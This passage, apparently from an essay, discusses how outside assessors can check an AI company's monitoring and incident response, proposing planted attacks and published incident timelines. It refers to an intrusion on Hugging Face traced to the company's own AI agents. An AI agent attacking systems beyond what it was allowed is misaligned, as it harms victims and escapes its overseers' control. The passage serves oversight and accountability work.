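Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but letting the company choose interviewees would still be a problem for an assessment of response, because it may not pick the people who were on duty on a night when the response was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four assessors credible and welcomes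 the work, but says it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Assessors with good access may still struggle to make sense of what they find. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as saying that the outputs of the team's AI agents were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Planted attacks help with this problem too, because assessors know in advance what the logs should contain and can check whether their own tools find it.

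People without any access could use published incident data to make a rougher check. A company could list when each incident began, when it noticed, when the response took effect and what the attacker obtained, without revealing how the detector works. The number of incidents alone would be misleading, because a company with a broken monitor might report none. Results from planted attacks would help readers interpret a low number.

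Publishing who noticed each incident first would also help. If a company lists 20 incidents and learned of 8 from victims, researchers or journalists, its own detection missed or was slower on 40% of them. The true share would be higher if there were also incidents that nobody noticed. The Hugging Face attack counts against OpenAI by this measure, since the victim disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.
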